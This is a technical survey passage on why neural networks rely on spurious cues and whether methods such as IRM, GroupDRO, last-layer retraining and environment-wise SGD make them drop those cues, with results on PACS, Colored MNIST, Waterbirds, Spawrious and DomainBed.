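A rearranged version of PACS helps distinguish these possibilities. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) grouped the dataset's seven classes into two, "urban" (dogs, guitars, houses and people) and "non-urban" (elephants, giraffes and horses). The first environment contains urban cartoons and non-urban paintings, the second contains urban paintings and non-urban cartoons, and the third contains ordinary photographs. Artistic style therefore perfectly predicts the class in each of the first two environments,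 but the relationship reverses between them.

With one of the mixed environments hidden, ERM scored 31.2% or 42.8%, depending on which one, which is poor for a choice between two classes. The drawings themselves hadn't become harder to recognize, since ERM got 88.1% on paintings and 78.0% on cartoons in DomainBed's ordinary version of PACS, which has seven classes. With the photographs hidden, both mixed environments were in training, style largely cancelled out, and ERM scored 97.6%. Photographs are an easy case in ordinary PACS too, so the cancellation doesn't fully explain that score. Still, ERM evidently relied heavily on style when it was useful in the training data and found usable features of the objects when it wasn't. IRM's scores were much the same, at 30.3%, 39.0% and 94.9%.

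Salaudeen and Koyejo also added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST and chose all settings using test images. They tested ERM in the reversed environment, where colour is right 10% of the time, and trained it on the other three. ERM did far better when the added environment contradicted the colour cue than when it only weakened it. If colour is right 70% of the time in the added environment, it is right 80% of the time across the training data, so the best rule for the pooled data still follows colour, and ERM scored only 16.3%. If colour is right 20% of the time in the added environment, its overall reliability falls to 63%, below shape's 75%, and ERM scored 52.6%.

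In that second case, ERM's 52.6% is well below the 75% that the best pooled rule would have scored. ERM scored between 52.6% and 67.0% across the four environments, and did worst where colour was most informative, in either direction, in the remaining training data. This fits the earlier evidence that real networks keep using an easy cue past the point where the averaging rule would drop it. GroupDRO did much better, scoring 70% to 72% in every environment, presumably because it gives extra weight to whichever environment contradicts the colour cue.

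TCRI, their own method, trains two sets of features to be independent of each other once the label is known, and predicts only from the set whose relation to the label is stable. On the original Colored MNIST, its two versions scored 51% and 53% in the reversed environment, far above ERM's 10%, but only 55% to 60% in the other two, where ERM scored over 70%. Random guessing would score 50% in all three. Much of the method's stability therefore seems to come from learning little, which would pass any test that measures only invariance.

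### Spawrious

Specialized methods can beat ERM without using any test images. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) showed this with *Spawrious*, a set of about 152,000 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one of its hardest tests, 97% of the bulldog pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other are set in the jungle, and the rest are set on a beach. Each of the other breeds has its own main background in the same proportions, with the rest of its pictures also set on the beach. The test pictures swap the breeds' main backgrounds, so bulldogs, for example, appear in the mountains.

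With ResNet50, a standard image network, ERM had the lowest average over six such tests, at 70.2%. IRM reached 71.9%, and CORAL had the highest average, at 77.5%. But the order depends on the network. With the smaller ResNet18, IRM came last at 60.6%, ERM scored 63.1%, and MMD-AAE led with 71.9%. With ResNet50, MMD-AAE scored about the same as ERM. All the methods scored 98% to 99% on familiar data, so these differences weren't visible there.

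Lynch and colleagues expected the change from 97% to 87% to help methods such as IRM detect the problem. Under IRM's own condition it can't, because the relation between background and breed is the same in both training environments: a jungle picture always shows a bulldog, and a beach picture is equally likely to show any of the four breeds. The background is therefore an invariant feature until the test reverses the relation. Only the share of beach pictures changes between the training environments, and CORAL can use that difference. So CORAL's success in this test doesn't show that searching for stable relations between features and labels improves results.

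### Which benchmarks can tell methods apart?

A benchmark for removing spurious cues is of little use if ERM does well on it. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) formally requires that ERM do clearly worse on some groups of examples than on others. It also requires that a benchmark give different methods different scores and agree with other benchmarks of similar difficulty.

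Several popular benchmarks fail at least one of these tests. On ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ordinary photographs, ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.65 points across groups, and the standard deviation across methods was about 2 points. On Colored MNIST, the figures were 36 and 22 points. The two standard deviations rose together across benchmarks, so methods tended to perform similarly where ERM had no weak group. No single method was best on all the valid benchmarks either. The best method on Waterbirds, where bird species correlate with land or water backgrounds, was the second worst on another benchmark, NICO++.

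Another warning sign is that classifiers that do better on familiar data also do better in the new environment, which means the benchmark has no cue that a classifier would gain by dropping. Much of DomainBed looks like this. With Colored MNIST left out, ERM's average accuracy is only 1.2 points higher when its settings are chosen with test images than when they are chosen by accuracy on familiar data. In Colored MNIST's reversed environment, by contrast, classifiers that do better on familiar data do worse on the test. Salaudeen and Koyejo suspect that on many benchmarks the new environment is close to a mixture of the training ones. They cite theoretical work by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, which suggests that ERM already offers the best worst-case guarantee in such cases.

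Pretraining raises a further doubt. DomainBed's networks for natural images were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of mostly photographs. When the photographs in PACS are held out, they are therefore hardly a new kind of image for such a network. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes the standard protocol for not addressing the role of pretrained weights.

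The doubt is greater for models that learn from the open web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) studied CLIP, which learns from captioned images. At least 7.9% of its web-scraped training images were drawings, paintings or similar artworks, compared with at least 0.4% for ImageNet. When CLIP was trained on 57 million natural images with the artworks filtered out, it was noticeably worse at recognizing artworks. Much of its apparent ability to generalize had come from training on examples of the supposedly new domain. Several test sets were also mixed, with at least 5% of their images belonging to the opposite category. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports a consistent result from 33 test datasets. After further training on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on the datasets least like ImageNet.

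Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) uses five DomainBed datasets as the standard tests, and Colored MNIST isn't among them. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between the two kinds of shift to tables of data, but tests only diversity shift. A method can still gain a good reputation for generalizing without being tested on a reversed cue.

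### Where IRM itself fails

Better benchmarks wouldn't necessarily show that IRM works. Another result by Rosenfeld and colleagues, summarized by Salaudeen and Koyejo, is that IRM can fail to remove spurious cues unless there are more environments than cues. With too few environments, a combination of unreliable cues can look reliable. Suppose cue A has strength 3 in one environment and 1 in the other, and cue B has strength 4 and 2. Both cues vary, but B minus A has strength 1 in both environments. If the noise stays the same, IRM has no basis for rejecting that difference. In a third environment where A has strength 1 and B has −1, the difference has strength −2, so it points in the opposite direction.

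Kamath and colleagues showed that the practical penalty can allow a rule that relies on colour, using the earlier example in which shape is more reliable than colour in both training environments. A rule based on shape alone gives the answer indicated by shape a probability of 90%, whatever the colour. Another rule gives that answer a probability of 98% when colour agrees with shape and 65% when it disagrees. Both rules have a penalty of exactly zero in both environments, but the second has a lower training error, so IRM selects it. ERM's probabilities are 97% and 72%, so the supposedly invariant rule relies on colour more than ERM does.

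This can happen because the penalty only tests whether scaling the whole output up or down would reduce the error. The rule is overconfident when the cues agree and underconfident when they disagree, and these two errors cancel in that test. A full test of invariance would examine the two cases separately and reject the rule. The same calculation finds no such rule for the original Colored MNIST, so success there doesn't guarantee success on a closely related problem.

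Even a perfect criterion might be impractical to optimize. Zhou and colleagues constructed problems in which a moderate amount of data is enough to identify the single invariant direction. An exhaustive search finds it, but takes exponential time. They prove that any fast algorithm for finding it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem they assume is hard. That assumption is stronger than the standard ones in the field, and the proof concerns specially built worst cases. The construction needs only two environments, and adding more doesn't remove the difficulty.

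Real problems often have structure that makes the search easier. Colour in Colored MNIST, for example, is one simple feature whose reliability changes sharply, so comparing each feature's correlation with the label across environments would reveal it. Zhou and colleagues expect the search to be harder on DomainBed's other datasets, where environments differ in many subtle ways.

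## Does a network drop a cue it does not need?

In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape predicts the wrong label a quarter of the time, so a classifier can improve its accuracy by also using colour. With reward, however, there is often a goal that earns full reward in every environment. Such a goal corresponds to an invariant feature that predicts the label perfectly, and the cue's weight is then zero under the regression formula given earlier.

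Neural networks often use a cue they do not need. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds, the bird alone is always enough to determine the class, but 95% of the training images also show the bird against a matching background, land for land birds and water for water birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained an ordinary network on these images in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Its accuracy was 98.1% when backgrounds were mixed as in training, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background.

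A rule that uses only the bird and a rule that also uses some of the background can both get every training image right, so average error doesn't explain why training produces one rather than the other. That depends on how gradient descent reaches a solution.

### Small weights and hard examples

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied why a network uses a cue it does not need. They made their tasks as easy as possible, with an invariant feature that predicts the label perfectly and that a linear classifier can use, and a cue that is sometimes wrong. They found two mechanisms, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

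Geometric skew affects which classifier training converges to. On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that a classifier using only the invariant feature needs larger weights as the training set grows, probably because a larger set contains more hard examples. Most examples agree with the cue, so they include many hard ones, while the few that contradict it tend to be easier to fit.

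Suppose each animal has a shape score $x$, positive for cows and negative for camels, and the background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Among the many animals on their usual background, the hardest has a shape score of only 0.2 in the right direction. Among the few on the other background, the hardest has a score of 1. Shape alone separates the classes perfectly, but it needs a weight of 5 to bring the hardest animal's score up to 1. With a background weight as well, the conditions are

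$$0.2\,w_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{grass}} \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{shape}} - w_{\text{grass}} \ge 1.$$

The smallest solution is $w_{\text{shape}} = 5/3$ and $w_{\text{grass}} = 2/3$. Its length is about 1.8, compared with 5 without the background, so the max-margin classifier uses it. The classifier makes no training errors, but if the backgrounds are reversed, it misclassifies every animal whose shape score is below 0.4.

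Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit only the contradicting examples by the invariant feature, divided by the size needed to fit all the examples that way. In the illustration, $r$ is 1/5. For a cue that takes the values +1 and −1, the max-margin weight satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

As contradicting examples become rarer, $r$ shrinks towards 0 and the cue's minimum possible weight approaches 1. Reversing the cue can then turn a score of 1 into −1. If the cue is unrelated to the label, the two groups are about equally large, $r$ is close to 1, and the weight has to be close to 0.

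### A cue's share falls very slowly

Statistical skew can occur even if the max-margin classifier gives the cue no weight. Suppose every animal has a shape score of exactly 1 in the right direction, and the background agrees with the label in a fraction $p$ of the images. The max-margin classifier then has no background weight. But gradient descent starts from zero, and at first every image has the same influence. With $p = 0.9$, nine images raise the background weight for each one that lowers it, so the background weight initially grows 80% as fast as the shape weight.

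For a simple loss that decays exponentially with the score, the weights after training time $t$ (roughly, the number of steps times their size) are

$$w_{\text{shape}},\, w_{\text{grass}} = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) \pm \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big],$$

with the plus sign for shape and the minus sign for grass.

| Training time | Shape weight | Grass weight | Grass weight as a share of shape weight |
|---|---|---|---|
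| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 1.1 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 8% |

The grass weight never falls but soon levels off at about 1.1. Its share shrinks only because the shape weight keeps growing logarithmically, so halving the share requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the share shrinks as $1/\ln t$ in any of their easy tasks without geometric skew. They also prove that a more reliable cue keeps a larger share.

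The classifier in the table still gets all four kinds of training image right, because shape always has more weight than grass. The weight left on grass can cause errors on new images in which the animal is harder to make out or the background is more vivid. After a training time of 1,000, for example, a misleading background changes the answer for any animal with a shape score below 0.17.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in real networks by making two copies of each training image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change which classifier has the largest margin, so any difference between training on the balanced and unbalanced sets had to come from the course of training. On both handwritten digits and small photographs,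 networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue.

This is a difficulty for step 4 of the invariance argument, in which training weakens a goal according to how much it reduces reward. Once the network gets the contradicting examples right, the cue no longer reduces reward on the training data, even if the network still gives it considerable weight.

### Gradient starvation and simple features

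In practice, unlike in the cases so far, the cue is often easier to learn than the animal's shape, since a patch of green takes less computation to detect than a cow. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two classes, this difference is about 0.5 at the start of training. It falls to 0.01 once grass alone has raised the probability for a cow in a pasture to 99%, so the network then learns about the cow's shape from that picture at about a fiftieth of the original rate.

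*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves for a simplified network with two linked features that strengthening the dominant one reduces the trained network's response to the other. It also describes an experiment with two curved clusters of points. When no straight line could separate the clusters, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the clusters were shifted slightly so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training and several standard methods for reducing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

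In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly networks prefer simple features. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to use it, and built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Shuffling the photographs among the images made essentially no difference to the network's outputs, while shuffling the digits reduced its accuracy to chance. On some artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even though it could reach only 95% accuracy and the others could reach 100%.

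These are extreme cases, because almost nothing in training contradicted the simple feature. When the cue points to the wrong class for an example, that example keeps influencing training until the network learns something else that classifies it correctly. Even a small share of such examples can therefore teach the network the intended feature, though it may still rely mostly on the cue.

### What retraining the last layer reveals

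Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks that follow a cue have also learned the intended feature. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new linear classifier and froze the rest. They trained the classifier on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and cue was equally common. Because the other layers were frozen, any improvement had to come from features the network already computed.

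| Dataset | Cue | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, GroupDRO | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
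| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

The new layer did about as well on the worst group as GroupDRO, which trains the whole network. Average accuracy fell because the model stopped using a cue that usually helps.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then retrained the last layer of GroupDRO networks too. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. After retraining, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across the study's six datasets, no specialized method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after this step. These methods apparently work mainly by changing how the last layer weighs the features, and hardly improve the features themselves.

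The same holds for new environments. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) trained networks on DomainBed datasets with one environment left out, froze the features, and then trained a new last layer on images from every environment, including the one left out. Accuracy on that environment was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. In most cases, training the whole network on the left-out environment did little better. With the features frozen, IRM also no longer did worse than ERM on DomainNet. On one DomainNet environment, IRM scored 60.9% and ERM 57.6%. But a version of ERM that compensated for the environments' different sizes scored 61.0%, so IRM's gain may have had little to do with invariance.

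These results show that ordinary training often leaves a network with usable versions of both features but too much weight on the cue. They do not show that the network would correct the weighting by itself, because someone had to supply the new last layer with data in which the cue was useless, or data from the environment where it would be used. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that features can be sufficient for a task without corresponding to anything meaningful.

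The networks may also have learned the intended feature before they were trained on the data that contained the cue. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer to a network that had been pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on Waterbirds. It scored 88.2% in the worst group, compared with 92.9% after further training on Waterbirds. A larger pretrained network scored 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. Waterbirds therefore provides little evidence about what a network learns when a cue is present.

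Better evidence comes from networks without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues used two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit on top as the cue and a harder picture below as the intended feature. When the cue was right in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier could recover the intended feature from the network almost as accurately as a network trained without the cue did. This mostly held even when the cue was always right and the network scored 0% on images where the two parts conflicted. The exception was images that paired digits with cars and trucks, where the two features differed most in difficulty. There, without contradicting examples, the network had not learned the harder feature well enough for a linear classifier to recover it.

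### Learning rates, optimizers and objectives

Many solutions fit the training data, so the training recipe can change how much a network relies on a cue even when the data stay the same. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with different learning rates, which set the size of each update. In most of their tests, the intended feature always predicted the label, while a simpler cue contradicted the label in 2.5% or 10% of the training images. Larger learning rates made networks more accurate on test images where the cue was uninformative, up to the point where training became unstable. The effect appeared in several kinds of network and also on the CelebA face dataset.

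Barsbey and colleagues offer an explanation that is a counterpart to gradient starvation. Networks learn the simple cue first, and large steps quickly make them very confident in it. Suppose the cue is wrong in 2.5% of images and the network always follows it. If the network is 73% confident, those images contribute about 10% of the total loss. At 99.3% confidence they contribute 95%, so they drive most of the next updates. With small steps, a network can keep the cue and memorize the exceptions. In support of this account, networks ended up more accurate when images contradicting the cue had contributed a larger share of the loss at some point in training. Barsbey and colleagues say they are still far from a complete explanation. The mechanism also requires that some training images contradict the cue.

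The optimizer matters too, but less predictably. Adam, a popular optimizer, rescales the step for each weight according to how large that weight's gradients have recently been. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative*, wrote the update as

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\hat m_i\,(\hat v_i + \epsilon)^{-p},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_i$ the recent average gradient, $\hat v_i$ the recent average squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Adam uses $p = 1/2$, while $p = 0$ removes the rescaling. If $\hat v_i$ is 0.0001, Adam multiplies the step by 100, whereas $p = -1/4$ divides it by 10.

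Zhang and Liu trained a linear classifier with 21 values of $p$ and five learning rates, on data with stable features, a cue whose reliability varied between environments, and heavy noise. As the learning rate increased, the value of $p$ that worked best in other environments fell. At the largest rate, the best $p$ was slightly negative, and the classifier put less weight on the cue relative to the stable features. A positive $p$ always did best on validation data from the training environment, so tuning the optimizer in the usual way led to a less robust setting. The gains were small, averaging at most 0.87 points across the other environments, and they ran each setting only once.

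Adam does not favour cues in every setting. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that, in small nonlinear networks, plain gradient descent found a straight boundary, while Adam found a curved one that used more features and held up better under some shifts. Adam also did better on several datasets with spurious cues. However, switching to Adam did not help in the experiment with two curved clusters. Which optimizer relies less on a cue seems to depend on the data and the learning rate.

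Changing what the network has to predict made a larger difference. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns how probable the whole image is under each label and picks the label that best accounts for the image. Grass may be enough to predict the label "cow", but not the pixels of a cow, so a generative classifier still gets a training signal from the animal after it has learned to use the grass.

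In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compared ordinary classifiers trained with ERM to generative classifiers, all without pretraining. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 32.2% with ERM and 79.4% with the generative classifier. On CelebA, it was 50.5% with ERM and 69.4% with the generative classifier. The gain on CivilComments was smaller, from 53.3% to 61.4%, and accuracy on familiar data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. The generative models also had different architectures from the ordinary classifiers, so the training objective may not account for the whole difference. ERM's 32.2% on Waterbirds is far below the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with a pretrained network, which also suggests that pretraining contributes a lot there.

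### In which sense does training discard the cue?

Ordinary training does not discard the cue if "discarded" means that the cue has no effect on familiar data. The worst-group scores come from new images of combinations that also occurred in training, and networks make many more errors on some of these combinations than on others.

There is more support for the claim that networks discard a cue if that means following the intended feature when the two conflict. Ordinary training doesn't reliably achieve this either, but training a new last layer can come close. On Waterbirds, it left a gap of only 1.3 points between average and worst-group accuracy. Large learning rates and generative objectives also reduce reliance on the cue, and neither requires anyone to identify it.

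Hardly any of the evidence suggests that networks erase cues they do not need. Izmailov and colleagues found that a linear classifier could still decode the background from networks trained on Waterbirds, with about 91% accuracy in the worst group, and that training did not consistently make the background easier or harder to decode. The exception was gender in CelebA, which became harder to decode in many of their networks.

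The method proposed in *Gradient Starvation* reduces a cue's influence when it conflicts with other features, but the network can still use the cue. The method penalizes very confident outputs, so that the network keeps learning other features from examples that agree with the cue. On Colored MNIST, it raised accuracy in the reversed environment from 23.7% to 68.4%, with settings chosen on test images. When the digits were removed, leaving only colour, the penalized and ordinary networks followed colour equally often and were both right 9.4% of the time. The ordinary network was completely confident in those answers and the penalized network was not, which is why a visible digit could overrule colour in the penalized network but usually not in the ordinary one. A network that discounts a cue only in conflicts may still follow it whenever the intended feature is too faint to outweigh it.

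## Does training on environments in turn differ from mixing them?

Suppose a network trains on photographs from two countries, and grass indicates a cow in one and a camel in the other. Pooled training averages the two countries' gradients at each update, while sequential training takes a step for one country before computing the gradient for the other. The two procedures can produce different networks from the same photographs. Taking turns can prevent a network from learning a cue at all, or make it learn each environment's cue and then overwrite it with the next, depending on the step size and the time spent in each environment.

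### A setting where taking turns removes the cue

The theoretical result closest to the invariance argument comes from Xu, Gu and Fang (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*. They study matrix sensing, a kind of regression in which each input $X$ is a square table of numbers and the learner has to work out a hidden matrix from the outputs. In environment $e$, the output is

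$$y = \langle X, A^\star\rangle + \langle X, A^{(e)}\rangle,$$

where $\langle X, A\rangle$ means multiplying the matching entries of two matrices and adding up the results. The invariant signal $A^\star$ is the same in every environment. The cue $A^{(e)}$ always lies in the same few directions, but its strength in each direction changes between environments and can be negative. The learner fits a matrix of the form $UU^\top$, starting from a very small $U$. It uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates $U$ after every batch of examples, and nothing in the objective penalizes use of the cue.

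Xu and colleagues compare two ways of filling the batches. HeteroSGD picks an environment at random for each update and takes the whole batch from it. PooledSGD picks an environment at random for each example, so every batch is a mixture. In the long run, both draw equally on every environment.

The first theorem shows that HeteroSGD ends up close to $A^\star$ alone, with probability above 99%, if the cue's strength varies enough and the step size is in a certain range. The second theorem covers a case where the cue is, on average, as strong as the invariant signal. PooledSGD then approaches $A^\star$ plus the average cue and isn't close to $A^\star$ at any earlier point, so stopping sooner wouldn't help.

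### Why the cue's weight shrinks

The mechanism is easiest to follow with one invariant direction of strength 1 and one cue direction of strength $s$. Let $r$ and $q$ be the learner's weights on them. Because the learner fits $UU^\top$, the strengths it assigns are the squares, $r^2$ and $q^2$. If the two directions don't overlap, an update with step size $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$r\,[1+\eta(1-r^2)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad q\,[1+\eta(s-q^2)].$$

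While both weights are small, each update therefore multiplies $r$ by about $1+\eta$ and $q$ by about $1+\eta s$.

Now let $s$ be $1+M$ in half of the environments and $1-M$ in the other half, with $\eta = 0.05$. The average factor for the cue is 1.05 for any $M$. Pooled batches apply roughly that average at every update, so the cue grows as fast as the invariant signal. With one environment per update, the factors multiply instead. For $M=8$ they are 1.45 and 0.65, and their product is only 0.94.

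| Spread $M$ | Factor when $s=1+M$ | Factor when $s=1-M$ | Product of the two | Cue's weight after 142 updates, starting from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.016 |
| 6.4 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.000015 |

The last column is calculated by assuming that the two kinds of environment occur equally often and ignoring the small $q^2$ term. In 142 updates, the weight on the invariant signal would grow from 0.001 to about 1.

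The product is $(1+\eta)^2-\eta^2M^2$, so the cue shrinks only if $M$ exceeds $\sqrt{1+2/\eta}$. This threshold is 6.4 for a step size of 0.05 and 14.2 for 0.01. If $M$ is too large, however, the updates overshoot and the cue's weight grows again, with its sign alternating. With a step size of 0.05, this happens when $M$ is above 29.

In simulations by Xu and colleagues with the same step size, the change occurs at about $M=5$, a little below 6.4. This is probably because the cue still grows just below the threshold, but too slowly to matter by the time the invariant signal has been learned, as the row for $M=5$ shows. When they varied the step size in other simulations, the cue disappeared once the step size reached 0.05.

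When the environments come in random order, the weight shrinks in a typical run, but a few runs happen to get many more favourable updates than unfavourable ones. Because of those runs, the average weight across all runs grows by 5% per update, even at $M=8$. The proof therefore tracks a fractional power of the weight, which reduces the influence of rare large values.

### How much variation does the theorem need?

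Both factors in the table exceed 1 unless the cue's strength is negative in some environment. Colour in Colored MNIST, with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 in the two original training environments, would have factors of 1.04 and 1.03. This mechanism can't remove a cue whose strength is positive in every training environment, whatever the step size or the order of environments. Training on environments in turn therefore doesn't repair the invariance argument where step 3 fails, that is, where training doesn't include a conflict for every local goal.

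Even a reversal is not enough for the theorem. It assumes that the cue's strength never exceeds some bound $M_1$ in size, and that the variance of its strength, divided by one plus the size of its mean, is greater than some number $M_2$. The step size must then satisfy

$$\frac{24}{M_2} < \eta < \frac{1}{64M_1}.$$

A step size that meets both conditions exists only if $M_2$ is more than 1,536 times $M_1$. Since the variance can't exceed $M_1^2$, some environments must have a cue more than 1,536 times as strong as the invariant signal. In the two-strength example, where the mean is 1, $M$ must exceed about 3,073, and the permitted step size is then around 0.000005. At $M=8$, the theorem would require a step size both above 0.75 and below 0.0017.

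The simulations are therefore well outside the range that the theorem covers. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and the simulations suggest that these are too. But the proof alone does not establish anything about cues of ordinary strength.

A cue that varies this much is also of little use on average. In the example, ignoring the cue leaves a squared error of $1+M^2$ in its direction, and using its average strength leaves $M^2$. At $M=8$ these errors are 65 and 64, so using the cue that HeteroSGD removes would reduce this error by only 1.5%. At the theorem's minimum $M$, the reduction is about one part in nine million. The invariance argument needs training to remove proxies that usually earn reward, which would be much more useful than this cue.

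The cue direction must also barely overlap with the invariant signal, because otherwise an update that changes one changes the other. If there are several cue directions, each must vary almost separately from the others. Xu and colleagues report that recovery can fail when the terms that mix the cue directions are as large as the cues' own strengths.

Xu and colleagues extend the result to a two-layer network that squares the output of each neuron, where separate groups of neurons correspond to the invariant features and the cues. They have no proof for deep networks with standard activation functions, or for classification or reinforcement learning. They conjecture that variation between environments and randomness in training are both necessary. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) describes a related effect, in which SGD learns a weak shared feature with a large learning rate but barely learns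 it with a small one. In that setting, each update involves a new distracting direction but the same shared one.

### Taking turns aligns gradients

A more general calculation applies to any smooth loss, including that of a deep network. Suppose a network with parameters $x$ takes a step of size $\alpha$ on environment $i$ and then one on environment $j$. The second gradient is computed at the new position, where it is approximately

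$$\nabla f_j(x) - \alpha\,\nabla^2 f_j(x)\,\nabla f_i(x).$$

The first term is the gradient that pooled training would use. Dandi, Barba and Jaggi (2021) show in *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning* that when the two orders are equally likely, the second term on average moves the parameters in the direction that increases the inner product $\nabla f_i\cdot\nabla f_j$. The two gradients come to point in more similar directions, so a step that helps in one environment is more likely to help in the other.

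For longer sequences, they find that SGD approximately follows the gradient of

$$f(x) + \frac{\alpha}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\right\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the average loss over the $K$ batches. The added term penalizes disagreement between batches in proportion to the step size. It disappears if all the data go into one large batch, since there is then nothing to disagree.

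For the cue in the table, this formula predicts that the weight shrinks when $M$ exceeds $\sqrt{2/\alpha}$. With a step size of 0.05, this threshold is 6.3, almost the same as the 6.4 from multiplying the factors. So the oscillation in matrix sensing is, to a close approximation, an instance of gradient alignment.

The formula also shows why taking turns makes no such difference in a simpler model, plain regression on one cue. There, an update moves the weight $b$ by $\eta(s-b)$, so the gradients from two environments differ by the same amount whatever $b$ is. The penalty is therefore constant and doesn't favour any weight. With small steps, $b$ settles near the cue's average strength, as in pooled training. In matrix sensing, by contrast, the gradient is proportional to the weight, so a smaller weight on the cue means less disagreement. Deep networks also multiply weights together across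 layers, so a similar effect in them is plausible.

### Fish, an algorithm built on alignment

Researchers have tried to exploit this effect. Reptile, a method for training networks that adapt quickly to new tasks, takes several steps on batches from one task and then moves the original network part of the way towards the result. This aligns gradients between batches of the same task. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021) changed the procedure to align gradients between environments. Their algorithm, Fish, copies the network, trains the copy on one batch from each environment in random order, and moves the original part of the way towards the copy. They prove that for very small steps, the difference between this update and an ordinary pooled one points in the direction that most increases the inner products between gradients from different environments.

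Fish worked well on an artificial task in which the network had to tell squares from ovals. Each environment used its own two colours, one for each shape, but in the test the colours no longer indicated the shape. With ten environments, Fish was 100% accurate, while ERM was at chance. ERM stayed near chance up to 20 environments and reached 95% only with 40 or more, presumably because memorizing so many pairs of colours became harder than learning the shapes. Learning the shapes helps in every environment, while learning one environment's colours helps only there, and inner products between gradients reflect this difference.

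Shi and colleagues also tested grouping the examples at random instead of by environment, with the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. Small sequential steps were therefore not enough unless each step used data from a single environment.

Results on more realistic data were mixed. Fish had the best score on four of six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 56.0% for ERM and 69.1% for GroupDRO. But on wildlife photographs from 324 camera locations, it scored 22.0, compared with 31.0 for ERM, on a measure that weights all species equally. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the large number of environments, which they say such methods commonly handle poorly.

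On DomainBed, Fish averaged 67.1% and ERM 67.0%. Fish scored 51.6% on Colored MNIST, no better than the other methods. We would expect this from the theory in the hard case, where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Relying more on colour helps in both environments, so their gradients already point in similar directions until colour has considerable weight.

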